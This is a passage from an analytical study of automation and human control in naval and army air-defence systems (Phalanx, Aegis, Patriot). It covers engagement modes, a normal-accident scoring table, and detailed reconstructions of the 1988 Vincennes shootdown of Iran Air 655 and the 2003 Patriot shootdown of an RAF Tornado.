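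The crew directs Command and Decision with doctrine statements, which are if-then rules that they enter at a console. Montgomery (2019), in *Trust in the Machine*, a Naval War College paper by a serving Navy commander, lists what a statement can test:

- the track's position, including range, bearing and altitude
- its motion, including speed, course, whether it is inbound, and how close it will pass
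- its identity, such as friendly or hostile
- its IFF response
- its category (air, surface or subsurface)

Real doctrine statements are not public, but an invented one might have the system automatically engage any inbound air track that is below 100 meters, faster than 250 meters per second, within 30 kilometers and not answering IFF. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals, requires writers to describe how this hand-entered doctrine adjusts and selects the system's automated reactions.

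The "then" part of a statement can set different amounts of automation. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four settings, which differ in how much of the firing solution (the calculation of how to hit the target) the computer prepares and in whether a person has to act before launch.

| Setting | What the computer does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track for the crew to engage | No shot |
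| Semi-Auto | Prepares a firing solution | No shot |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the engagement | No shot |
| Auto-Special | Completes the engagement | Fires, if the launch key is on |

Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode in the usual sense, even though Auto SM has "auto" in its name. A crew can use several settings at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles, which give less warning.

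Scharre watched a Navy team demonstrate these settings on a simulator under Captain Galluch, who had commanded the destroyer Ramage. In manual, the team identified a target and launched in well under a minute. Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. In Auto-Special, the missiles launched within a few seconds of the crew unlocking the weapons.

A sea-skimming missile at 300 meters per second takes about 75 seconds to get from the horizon to within 5 kilometers of the ship. The interceptor takes about eight seconds to reach it, which leaves 67 to track it, decide and launch. On these times, a crew could handle one missile in manual. At 900 meters per second, the missile takes only 25 seconds, which leaves about 17 after the interceptor's flight. Manual would probably be too slow, and Semi-Auto might be too. The demonstration times are probably optimistic, because the team was expecting a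 single target that its captain had arranged.

Galluch's case for Auto-Special was mostly about workload. Galluch told Scharre that manual control works for one or two missiles, but a watch team has only ten or twelve people. They may already be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats when several cruise missiles arrive from different directions. The crew therefore prepares non-saturation doctrine for times when people can examine each threat, and saturation doctrine for attacks that would overwhelm them.

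Work on the statements begins months before a deployment. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors studies the mission and the intelligence and recommends statements to the captain. Only the captain can authorize them, but the captain may give the officer on watch written authority to activate them. The crew tests how the statements overlap and groups them into packages that it can switch on with one button. Montgomery adds that the crew should revise the statements when the ship moves to a region with different threats.

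A physical switch, the Fire Inhibit Switch, can also block launching. A light shows red when a sailor inserts the key and green when the sailor turns it to the right. With the light red or the key out, no firing voltage can reach the weapons, even if the software sends a firing command. Scharre describes the switch as covering any of the ship's weapons, while Montgomery mentions only the vertical missile launchers. On reaching its patrol area, a crew can test the doctrine live by locking the weapons with the key, turning the doctrine on and seeing whether any ordinary traffic would have triggered a shot.

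The crew can still abort after launch. At the end of the demonstration, Galluch's team let Auto-Special fire and then pressed a button to abort, and the simulated missile self-destructed a few seconds later.

Montgomery argues that the key turns Aegis from a supervised automatic system into one that needs a person's approval, but this is true only while the key is off. In the demonstration, the officer turned it on for each shot and off immediately afterwards, which was almost like approving each target. In a mass attack, the crew would have to leave the key on for Auto-Special to be of much use. Aegis could then fire any shot that the doctrine calls for without anyone having to look at the individual tracks.

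Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine active, so in practice an Aegis ship normally engages nothing until someone acts. This default protects other people's aircraft at some risk to the ship. Montgomery illustrates the risk with a fictional destroyer near a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Its key is off, and supersonic missiles hit the ship just as its own missiles begin to climb.

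The Navy designed Aegis to connect with almost everything else on the ship. Young (1992) explains in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* that radar-directed missiles depend on feedback loops too fast for people to manage by hand. Engineers also linked Aegis's command and control components to those used against ships and submarines. In Perrow's terms, one part now does several jobs, and a problem in one kind of warfare can affect another.

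The designers tried to find unwanted interactions early. On most older ships, the main parts of the combat system were first assembled on board. For Aegis, according to Young, the Navy assembled nearly all of them at a test site on land and simulated the missiles and launchers. Such a test can expose faults in the equipment and its connections, but it cannot cover every doctrine statement that a crew will write years later.

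### Patriot

Montgomery recounts that in the late 1960s the Pentagon studied whether the Army and Navy could build a common air defense weapon and concluded that complete commonality was not practical. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis then developed separately, and Patriot crews ended up with much less control over their system's rules than Aegis crews.

Patriot batteries and their control stations report to a battalion command post, where an officer called the tactical director coordinates them. The order that leads to a shot may come from the battalion, so the person giving it may not see which engagement mode the battery is in.

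The computer compares a track's speed and altitude and, for aircraft, its transponder reply with secret profiles of enemy aircraft and missiles. If the track fits a profile, the operators' screens show it as hostile.

Hawley refers to batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", so a crew can evidently let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles while keeping it in semi-automatic for aircraft. The computer's classification of a target determines which setting applies, so the system can still fire automatically at an aircraft it has mislabeled as a ballistic missile.

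An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the system's automatic logic came from Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Once people had authorized it to begin, its computer largely ran the battle.

That design made sense for Safeguard. No airliners or friendly fighters fly at the edge of space, and in a nuclear war, waiting was likely to do more harm than a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower down, in crowded air where tracks are often ambiguous. The Army had put logic from an anti-missile system into a weapon built to shoot down aircraft, and did not start adding a limited ability to hit ballistic missiles until 1988. Hawley says the Army used the logic because it was available and might have been useful in some Cold War emergencies.

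The evidence for this inheritance is one engineer's remark, which Hawley recalled in print decades later. No public design document shows how much of the code or logic the contractor reused. Hawley's main criticism concerns how the automatic mode behaves, so it does not depend on how much was reused.

Hawley criticizes this mode as "mostly an all-or-none operating mode" with few "decision leverage points", meaning places where an operator can influence the engagement while it is running. He also calls the algorithms brittle, because they cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. In automatic mode, the operator has to notice such a situation and step in before the missile arrives.

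"Mostly" is a fair qualification, because crews can treat missiles and aircraft differently, turn off automatic fire for a whole class of targets or a single track, and abort a missile in flight. But these controls are less precise than doctrine statements. Hawley describes no way for a crew to limit automatic fire to tracks from one direction or above a certain height.

Launcher readiness is a second way to stop automatic fire. A launcher on standby cannot fire, and one at ready can. Combined with the engagement mode, this gives four possibilities for a track that meets the firing criteria:

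| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No shot | No shot until the operator approves |
| Automatic | No shot | Fires unless the operator stops it |

When Patriot is in automatic mode, moving its launchers from standby to ready lets the system fire. The word "ready" suggests a preparatory step that doesn't commit anyone to firing, and in April 2003 an order meant only to prepare the launchers led to a launch. The Aegis key has much the same electrical function, but turning it to green clearly means that the weapons are live.

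Before launch, a Patriot crew can set the mode, hold a track and put launchers on standby. Since 2003 the Army has also taught crews to query how the computer classified and identified a track. After launch they can abort, but the PAC-3 interceptor turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. If the track was false and a real aircraft is nearby, the seeker may find the aircraft.

Hawley accepts automatic mode against ballistic missiles. He also warns against trusting it too little, because checking each missile could overwhelm the operators when many arrive together. He objects to using the mode without enough skilled supervision where friendly aircraft are flying.

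Most of this describes Patriot as it was in the early 2000s. Hawley reports that the Army has since added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a shot. Whether it has also given operators more ways to influence the automatic logic is not public.

### Traceable rules and unexpected results

All three systems follow rules that people wrote, which seems to offer some protection against surprises. Montgomery uses categories from Scharre's book to distinguish automated machines from autonomous ones. Automated machines are complex but follow rules, and their actions are "more or less traceable", while autonomous machines pursue goals in ways their users may not be able to follow.

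This is an advantage because engineers who have recorded the inputs can replay an engagement, find the rule that produced the shot and change it. But tracing a shot afterwards is much easier than predicting it. Complexity in Perrow's sense concerns what operators can understand while events are happening, and a rule that an engineer can work out in an afternoon may not help an operator who has seven seconds to act.

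Traceable rules can still surprise people when the output of one rule is the input to another. Suppose Aegis lets a statement set a track's identity, and a crew enters two statements. To help sort tracks, the first labels any aircraft from a certain direction as hostile if it has not answered IFF for 30 seconds. To defend the ship, the second engages any inbound hostile aircraft within 40 kilometers. With both in effect, the system could shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. An investigator could trace the cause in minutes, but the sailors who wrote the statements, perhaps weeks apart, might never have considered them together.

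Twelve statements that a crew can switch on or off separately allow 4,096 combinations, far more than anyone would test. Grouping statements into packages reduces the problem, because the crew can test the few combinations it expects to use. Even then, the crew cannot tell from a test in today's air traffic what a package will do when the traffic changes.

Fixed rules also depend on measurements that contain random error. Suppose a rule applies to tracks faster than 250 meters per second, and a harmless aircraft is flying at 240. If the error in measured speed has a standard deviation of 10 meters per second, one measurement has a 16 percent chance of exceeding the limit. If the computer checks ten independent measurements and acts on the first that exceeds it, the chance is 82 percent. Real systems average successive measurements, which reduces this effect. Even so, a rule's result may depend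 on how often the computer applies it, which an operator reading the rule might not know.

There is some evidence that this is a practical problem for Aegis crews. Operators whom Montgomery interviewed were reluctant to let the system fire by itself because they believed the decision belonged to the commanding officer and because they did not fully trust the machine. Much of the distrust came from not understanding how doctrine statements interact, and from knowing that weather and coastlines can make a radar show false targets or miss real ones. The radar's error rate is classified. Montgomery cites only one interview here, with a former air defense instructor, so it is uncertain how common these views are in the fleet.

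Patriot's designers wrote its rules, so its crews are less likely to create a conflict between rules by accident, but also less likely to know what the rules contain. Scharre describes Aegis automation as carrying out the captain's intentions and Patriot's as carrying out those of its designers and testers, which the operators may not fully understand. Bode and Watts, who cataloged 28 air defense systems, argue that real human control requires operators to understand how a system selects targets and where it is known to fail. Crews can lack that understanding even when engineers can trace the code.

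### A provisional score

The scores below are judgments based on Perrow's eight questions, made without using the three designs' accident records. They cover the weapon and its crew, in automatic mode, against a fast missile. A 1 means linear or loosely coupled, and a 3 means complex or tightly coupled. An asterisk marks a score that unpublished information could plausibly change by a point. The totals weight every question equally only because there is no good basis for other weights.

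| Question | Phalanx | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Complexity** | | | |
| Does one part do several jobs? | 2: two radars, but one mount | 3: main radar and command computer serve many tasks | 3: one radar does nearly everything |
| Are there feedback loops? | 1: one main loop, planned and well understood | 3*: loops between radar and missiles, links to other kinds of fighting | 2*: radar, missile and battalion links |
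| Is the crew's information indirect? | 2: radar, plus a picture on newer mounts | 3: mostly symbols and labels | 3: mostly symbols and labels |
| Is the system hard for the crew to predict? | 1*: one built-in threat test | 2*: crew writes and tests the rules, but they interact | 3*: designers wrote the rules |
| **Complexity total (4–12)** | **6** | **11** | **11** |
| **Coupling** | | | |
| Is there little time to wait? | 3: about 5 to 16 seconds in range | 3: seconds against fast sea-skimmers | 3: short ballistic missile flights |
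| Is the order of steps fixed? | 3: one sequence | 2: settings vary by threat | 3*: few points of influence |
| Is there no substitute for this shot? | 3: last layer of defense | 1: other weapons behind it | 2: depends on neighboring batteries |
| Is there little slack? | 3: about 21 seconds of ammunition | 2: many missiles, small watch team | 2: several launchers, one radar |
| **Coupling total (4–12)** | **12** | **8** | **10** |

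On these scores, Phalanx is tightly coupled but fairly linear, and it would remain the most linear of the three even if every asterisked complexity score moved a point against that ranking. Aegis and Patriot are both complex, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which is more complex. Patriot scores as more tightly coupled than Aegis, but by only two points. If the target were an aircraft several minutes away and the computer had correctly classified the track as an aircraft, the waiting-time score would fall from 3 to 1 for both systems, giving coupling totals of 6 for Aegis and 8 for Patriot.

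## The 1988 Vincennes investigation

On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner, an Airbus A300, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis computers had recorded the radar measurements and the buttons that many of the operators pressed, so investigators could compare the data with the sailors' memories. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). It contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty and endorsements by General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

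### From takeoff to impact

The Navy was protecting tankers in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. After an Iraqi attack on the frigate Stark in 1987, commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to be shot at before responding. Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the July 4 weekend.

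That morning, Iranian gunboats fired at the cruiser's helicopter. Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery closed on the boats and opened fire at 0643 Greenwich time. Flight 655 was due to leave Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 0620 but took off at 0647, during the gunfight. A standing order required crews to label every track originating in Iran "unknown assumed enemy" ("unidentified assumed hostile" in Crowe's endorsement), and an operator gave the airliner this label as it crossed the coast.

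Distances in this table and below are in nautical miles, each 1.85 km.

| Time | Aegis data on Flight 655 | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | Operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 0649 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Operator reports a military IFF reply and a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
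| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Captain holds fire and orders a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 0653 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Reports of descent reach the captain late in this minute |
| 0654:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Captain turns the firing key |
| 0654:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | First missile leaves |
| 0654:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hits |

The airliner climbed throughout and stayed in its assigned 20-mile-wide corridor. It was about 3.4 miles from the centerline, and Will Rogers, the captain of Vincennes, treated this as evidence that it was not an airliner because other airliners had flown exactly along the line. The gunfight had brought Vincennes to within a mile of the centerline, so any airliner on that route would have come almost straight at the ship.

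The pilot never answered the warnings, which the cruiser broadcast on the military and civil distress frequencies. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* doubts that he heard them, because he was probably listening to approach control at Bandar Abbas and to the air traffic center in Tehran. According to Fogarty, each US ship in the Gulf had only one radio that could reach civil aircraft, and retuning it could take more than an hour. He also judged the warnings ambiguous because they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The pilot's silence was therefore weak evidence of hostility, much as a missing IFF reply is.

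### How the airliner became an F-14

The military reply was in Mode 2 (written "Mode II" in the Navy's records). Flight 655 had only a civil transponder and replied in Mode 3, with code 6760, throughout the flight.

The error probably came from a setting called the range gate, which limited one of the ship's IFF displays to replies from a chosen distance. The operator had to move the gate by hand to keep it on a moving track. The sailor in charge of identification selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. By 0649, the airliner was seven miles closer to the ship, but the gate was still over the airfield.

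The weather also contributed. A layer of air above the sea was acting as a duct, carrying radio signals much farther than usual, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered the ship. The operator would have read its reply, code 1100, as the airliner's. The crew associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

Nobody identified the aircraft that replied, so the only evidence for this explanation is the gate setting, the duct and the main Aegis record, which ties each reply to a track and held only Mode 3 for Flight 655. Fogarty also considered an Iranian C-130 transport that was replying in Mode 1 with code 11, which is easy to confuse with "II-1100". The C-130 is a less likely source because it did not take off until the missiles were launched, about four minutes after the F-14 report.

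The identification supervisor had checked a list of commercial flights and missed Flight 655. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to poor light, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure. The delay may have misled the crew in another way. On each of the previous two mornings, F-14s from Bandar Abbas had flown a patrol that began at about 0700. The airliner left at 0647, close enough to the patrol's usual start that the timing no longer clearly suggested an airliner. There is no record that anyone took it for an F-14 because of the timing.

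An operator then tagged the track "F-14" on a large shared screen, and the radio warnings changed from "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to "Iranian fighter" and later "Iranian F-14". One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this, but nobody pursued the possibility.

Crowe thought the Mode 2 error made little difference. He reasoned that without it the track would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that an attacker might send a civil code as a disguise. But the rules required positive identification before firing unless the aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. A crew will more easily see hostile intent in an aircraft that flies straight toward the ship and doesn't answer if they already believe it is a fighter.

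### The descent that did not happen

At about 15 miles, a petty officer who managed track information began reporting that the aircraft was losing altitude. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the sailors who made the reports.

Fogarty drew on the advice of two Navy medical specialists and suggested that stress had led the petty officer to fit the data to an attack he already expected, an effect called "scenario fulfillment". He also allowed that the petty officer may simply have read out the shrinking range and been misunderstood, or confused the range and altitude figures on the display.

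The specialists themselves considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people would misread their displays in the same way, according to Roberts (1992) in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*. Roberts took this passage from a book by Rogers, who had a stake in the answer. Their reasoning also depends on the witnesses having reached their beliefs separately. Crowe noted that three others supported the petty officer but that they might not have done so independently. They shared a voice circuit on which he repeated his reports at every opportunity, and by the end he was yelling.

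Another explanation is that the airliner's track number changed. Vincennes had first numbered it 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had numbered it 4131. The ships shared tracks over a data link, so Vincennes's computer adopted 4131 and dropped 4474, which was then assigned to a US Navy aircraft far to the southeast. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard, correctly, that it was descending at 450 knots, but the number now belonged to the Navy aircraft.

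*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a master's thesis, statistically compared the crew's recollections with the recorded data and supported Rogers's argument that a second aircraft was involved. It concluded that stress mattered less than the lack of corrective feedback that would have let the crew tell the two aircraft apart. Roberts, who supervised the thesis, identifies the second aircraft as an A-6 attack jet from the carrier Forrestal.

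The U.S. Department of Defense's timeline confirms part of this account:

- At 0648, Vincennes's system switched from 4474 to 4131.
- At 0651, the British warship Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, 100 to 120 miles away.
- At 0652, an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. Its speed was 448 knots.

The discrepancy in speed is the best evidence of a mix-up. Flight 655 was flying at about 380 knots, but two of the cruiser's crew remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots.

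Other evidence counts against it. The timeline includes no question from Rogers about 4474, but this proves little because the ship did not record internal voice circuits, as Roberts points out. The petty officer who reported the descent remembered the number changing when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away, so he apparently knew the new one. 4474 also vanished from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it and no later than about 0653:45, roughly when the false altitudes began to reach the captain.

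Fogarty concluded that no "crossover" had occurred on the data link, meaning that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out a sailor asking about the old number. The reassignment did occur, and it is plausible but unproven that it caused the false reports.

Several sailors recalled a low altitude of 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the wreckage, which fell through that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The falling wreckage cannot explain the altitude reports that Rogers heard before he fired.

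### Which mode Aegis was in

Censors blacked out the paragraph on the ship's weapons doctrine, but the recorded button presses show that Aegis was not in an automatic mode for this track. The sailor supervising the missile system requested a radar to guide the missiles at least 22 times before the launch sequence began. The computer rejected these requests because the officer at the anti-air warfare console had not completed the authorization. That officer pressed "engage" four times without first choosing a weapon, and the computer kept displaying "select weapon".

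Rogers turned the firing key at 0654:05. Three seconds later, the officer pressed the correct button, for the Standard missile. The missile supervisor then obtained the guidance radar, asked for and received spoken confirmation of the order, and pressed "firing authorize" at 0654:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

The launch thus needed at least four actions by three people. This fits the Manual or Semi-Auto setting that Scharre describes. In Auto-Special, the missiles could have launched without the last three actions once the key was on. The ship's Phalanx guns did not fire. One was out of order, and the other was in automatic mode under a "hold fire" order.

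Rogers had to judge whether the aircraft was a threat, and the other two were carrying out a decision already made, so these four actions were not independent checks on the target's identity. The console errors may have delayed the shot by a few seconds, but they gave nobody a reason to reconsider it.

### The captain's time

According to Crowe, the aircraft was closing at 5 to 6 miles a minute and Rogers had less than five minutes to decide. Rogers wanted to fire before the aircraft came much closer than 10 miles, because his missiles would become less effective inside that range. A fighter with Maverick missiles could have attacked from as far as 13 miles.

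Fogarty estimated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The aircraft was about 32 miles away when Rogers learned of it. At 6 miles a minute, it needed that long to cover the 22 miles to the 10-mile line.

Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter. Letting the aircraft come 10 miles closer gave him about 100 more seconds. The first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before his decision, and the aircraft covered another 2 or 3 miles in that time.

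Three minutes and 40 seconds is much longer than an Aegis crew gets against a fast sea-skimming missile, but Rogers was also fighting the gunboats, directing two other warships and dealing with the jammed gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, which threw books and equipment around the combat information center, the darkened room from which the crew fought. Crist estimated that Rogers's real window was less than a minute, as the aircraft neared 10 miles.

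Even so, 20 seconds was enough to read an altitude. Crist pointed out that a quick look at the adviser's own console would have exposed the error. He thought the adviser's last report, of a rapid descent toward the ship, "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this report was decisive, given everything else that Rogers did not know. Rogers testified that it was one piece of information among many.

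### Did Aegis perform as designed?

Fogarty found that Aegis "functioned as designed" and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crowe added that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. Its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

Although the system met its specification, it could still mislead its operators, and both admirals recommended changing the design. The large screens, which Rogers and his senior officers relied on, could not show altitude as it changed. Fogarty wanted an option to display altitude on those screens, along with an IFF gate that could follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending and asked for more work on how the displays presented information. One screen also drew the civil airway as a single line, although it was 20 miles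 wide.

The crew's organization was another weakness. Rogers had moved air defense coordination from the usual officer to the adviser beside him, who also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. Fogarty found that this workload reduced the adviser's ability to judge the aircraft independently. The officer left at the usual console had not finished qualifying for the post. The petty officer who later reported the descent saw him as weak and took over as leader. Fogarty nevertheless called the ship's battle doctrine sound and found no negligence. Ding argues that earlier choices in software development made the crew likely to fail.

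Others blame the ship's own conduct. Cox writes that Rogers had lobbied for a more active role, moved the ship 50 miles off its assigned station and followed the gunboats into Iranian waters. The boats were not attacking merchant ships at the time, and their burst of fire near the helicopter was probably a warning. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran, for starting the fight and letting an airliner fly into it. Rogers's conduct helps explain why the ship was in a gunfight under an airway, but not why sailors reported a climbing aircraft as descending.

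Commanders also had reason to fear for their careers if they waited too long to fire. The Navy had forced out the Stark's captain for failing to defend his ship, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *No Room for Error in Navy's Mission* a few days after the shootdown.

### Rochlin's argument about control

The most thorough criticism of the official finding came from Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley researcher who had studied how crews run aircraft carriers. Naval inquiries traditionally center on the captain, so the Navy's investigation considered whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. In *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, Rochlin (1990) objected to that question and asked instead how the information had become so wrong.

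His answer starts from the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. Someone exercising control has a reliable model of the situation, compares events with what the model predicts and corrects any deviation. Someone managing accepts that the model may be wrong and revises it along the way, like an outfielder who keeps adjusting while running to catch a fly ball. Control works well if the model fits, but otherwise people may keep correcting toward the wrong outcome.

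Rochlin thought modern weapons were pushing armed forces from management toward control. Missiles and jets move too fast for trial and error, so designers build central systems that collect all the data and direct the response. Such systems also couple units and levels of command more tightly, in Perrow's sense, so a misunderstanding in one place is harder to contain.

He compared Vincennes with the carriers he had studied. On the carriers, one officer assembles reports from many sources into a picture of the battle, and the equipment mainly supplies that officer with information. He argued that these roles were reversed on Vincennes. Aegis was the main system, and the captain largely decided whether to let it fire. The officer who should have integrated the information became one more input. The crew also had to trust abstract displays whose inner workings they could not see.

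Rochlin distinguished two kinds of error. A Type I error is missing or ignoring a real signal, as the Stark's crew did when they failed to prepare for an approaching Iraqi jet. A Type II error is accepting false or irrelevant information as true, or reading one's own assumptions into a situation, as the Vincennes's crew did. He expected complex equipment to shift accidents toward the second type. When machines seldom fail, operators get little practice recognizing signs of error, and they find it hard to tell their own guesses from what the equipment shows.

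Rochlin did not accept stress as an explanation, because stress and confusion are normal in battle and a warship that cannot work under them has failed as a weapon. He called the claim that Aegis had worked correctly "perhaps the most misleading statement of all", since without Aegis the shootdown might never have happened. In his view, the system included the crew and the organization as well as the machine, and it had produced the wrong result.

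Rochlin also drew a lesson from nuclear weapons, whose designers work hard both to prevent a mistaken launch and to make sure that an ordered one succeeds. He wanted the same attention to both kinds of failure in systems such as Aegis, which react faster and have fewer layers of restraint.

Rochlin's main evidence was the frigate Sides, which had less advanced equipment and tracked the same aircraft. Its crew judged the aircraft harmless seconds before Vincennes fired. The two ships' circumstances differed, although Rochlin wrote that they were precisely the same. Sides was not in a gunfight, and the airliner was flying past it but straight at Vincennes. According to Fogarty's findings, the frigate's captain called the aircraft a "non-threat" partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship and because F-14s were poor at attacking ships. That reasoning would have held even if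 the aircraft had been an F-14. Two of his sailors identified it as a commercial flight and said they had told a senior officer, who did not remember being told.

The comparison thus gives only limited support to the claim that simpler technology leads to better judgment. Rochlin gets stronger support from Cox's statement that the captain of Sides did not pass on his assessment because he assumed the Aegis ship had a better picture. The reputation of Aegis therefore helped keep a correction from reaching Rogers.

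Rochlin's distinction also fits how the adviser and petty officer behaved. Their model of the situation was an F-14 on an attack run, and they treated new information as confirming it. But Rogers's reorganization also contributed to their behavior, so Aegis alone cannot explain it.

### Complex interactions and tight coupling

Several of the interactions were complex in Perrow's sense. The wrong IFF reply depended on a fixed range gate, an atmospheric duct, a shared airfield and probably a military transponder that happened to be on. The gunfight put the ship under the airway, where an ordinary flight path looked like an attack. It also led to the jammed gun and the hard turn, which disrupted the room where the crew were trying to identify the aircraft. Several sailors and officers got their information from the same few people, so they seemed to agree partly because they were repeating the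 same reports.

This engagement scores about 9 out of 12 for coupling, where higher means tighter, even though a person approved it. Aegis scored only 6 on the same four questions in the earlier case, when it faced a correctly classified aircraft several minutes away. Here, time was short but not minimal (2), and the order of steps allowed some choice (2). Rogers had few good substitutes for the missiles, because one five-inch gun had jammed and one Phalanx was broken (2). He had almost no slack in staffing, because the same team was fighting the boats (3). He also had no fighter nearby that could look at the aircraft.

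Part of this tight coupling came from human decisions. The rules of engagement encouraged captains to fire before an attacker did, and the 10-mile deadline made sense only if the aircraft was hostile. When the crew mislabeled the airliner as hostile, they lost much of the time they needed to correct the mistake.

Normal accident theory explains much of this case, but not all of it. The range-gate error is the kind of interaction Perrow described, but it was foreseeable, because the Navy knew that operators had to move the gate by hand. The skipped altitude check was an ordinary human lapse. Leveson's theory fits these failures more directly, since feedback was missing at each point. The large screens did not show altitude, the gate did not follow the track, and the ship could not easily talk to the pilot. The case is harder to reconcile with high-reliability theory, because authority did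 move down the ranks on Vincennes, to a confident petty officer who was wrong.

### Would an automatic mode have done better?

Whether an automatic mode would have fired on Flight 655 depends on the doctrine the crew would have entered. The invented Aegis rule for low, fast tracks that do not answer IFF would have spared the airliner. It was about 4,100 meters up when the first missile hit, far above the rule's 100-meter limit. It was also too slow, at 197 meters per second, and was answering IFF in Mode 3. Aegis would have used the measured altitude rather than the one crew members shouted.

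A rule based on identity, such as a hypothetical one to fire at any inbound hostile aircraft within 40 kilometers (21.6 nautical miles), would have been worse. If Aegis had counted "assumed enemy" as hostile, it would have fired nearly two minutes earlier than the crew did. Its measurements would have been correct, but the label came from a person following a standing order. Rogers's decision to wait at 20 nautical miles would have come too late, because Aegis would already have fired.

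The ship's actual doctrine does not show which rule a crew would have chosen. One doctrine statement automatically labeled tracks "assumed enemy", but only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Another was supposed to alert operators to inbound aircraft between 15 and 30 miles away. Flight 655 crossed that whole zone, yet Fogarty recorded that no target triggered an alert. The published wording of the second statement presumably omits a condition.

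A rule that spared every climbing aircraft would have protected Flight 655, but an attacker could exploit it by climbing. The Navy's commanders in the Gulf considered a suicide attack by an apparently ordinary aircraft the most serious threat. An automatic mode would have kept the false reports of a descent out of the decision, but someone would still have had to decide in advance how it should treat an unanswered warning and a track from Bandar Abbas. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that had labeled every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

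## The 2003 Patriot investigations

Aboard Vincennes, crew members were wrong about the airliner's flight even though the computers had measured it correctly. During the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the first error was in the computer's identification of aircraft. Patriot batteries displayed friendly jets as incoming missiles, and Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between these two shootdowns, the pilot of an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto the jet.

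The public record is less complete than it is for Vincennes. The US Army's inquiry reports are classified, so any account must rely on two official summaries, press reports and Hawley, whose team read inquiry documents while studying the incidents for the Army in 2004. These sources disagree on several points, including how involved the operators were in each shot.

### The Tornado

The fullest account of the first incident is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The missile hit at 2348 Greenwich time on 22 March, or 0248 on 23 March in Kuwait, which partly explains why sources date the incident differently. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 meters).

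The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery interrogated the track for IFF and got no reply. The rules of engagement let the crew fire on anti-radiation missiles in self-defense, and they fired.

The RAF's board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side. One was the computer's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile. These were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world, and a Tornado starting its descent toward its airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

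A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the wrong label. The ground crew had checked Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any interrogation during the mission. The most likely cause was a kind of power failure that might give no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had procedures for returning with a failed transponder, but the airmen could use them only if they knew it had failed.

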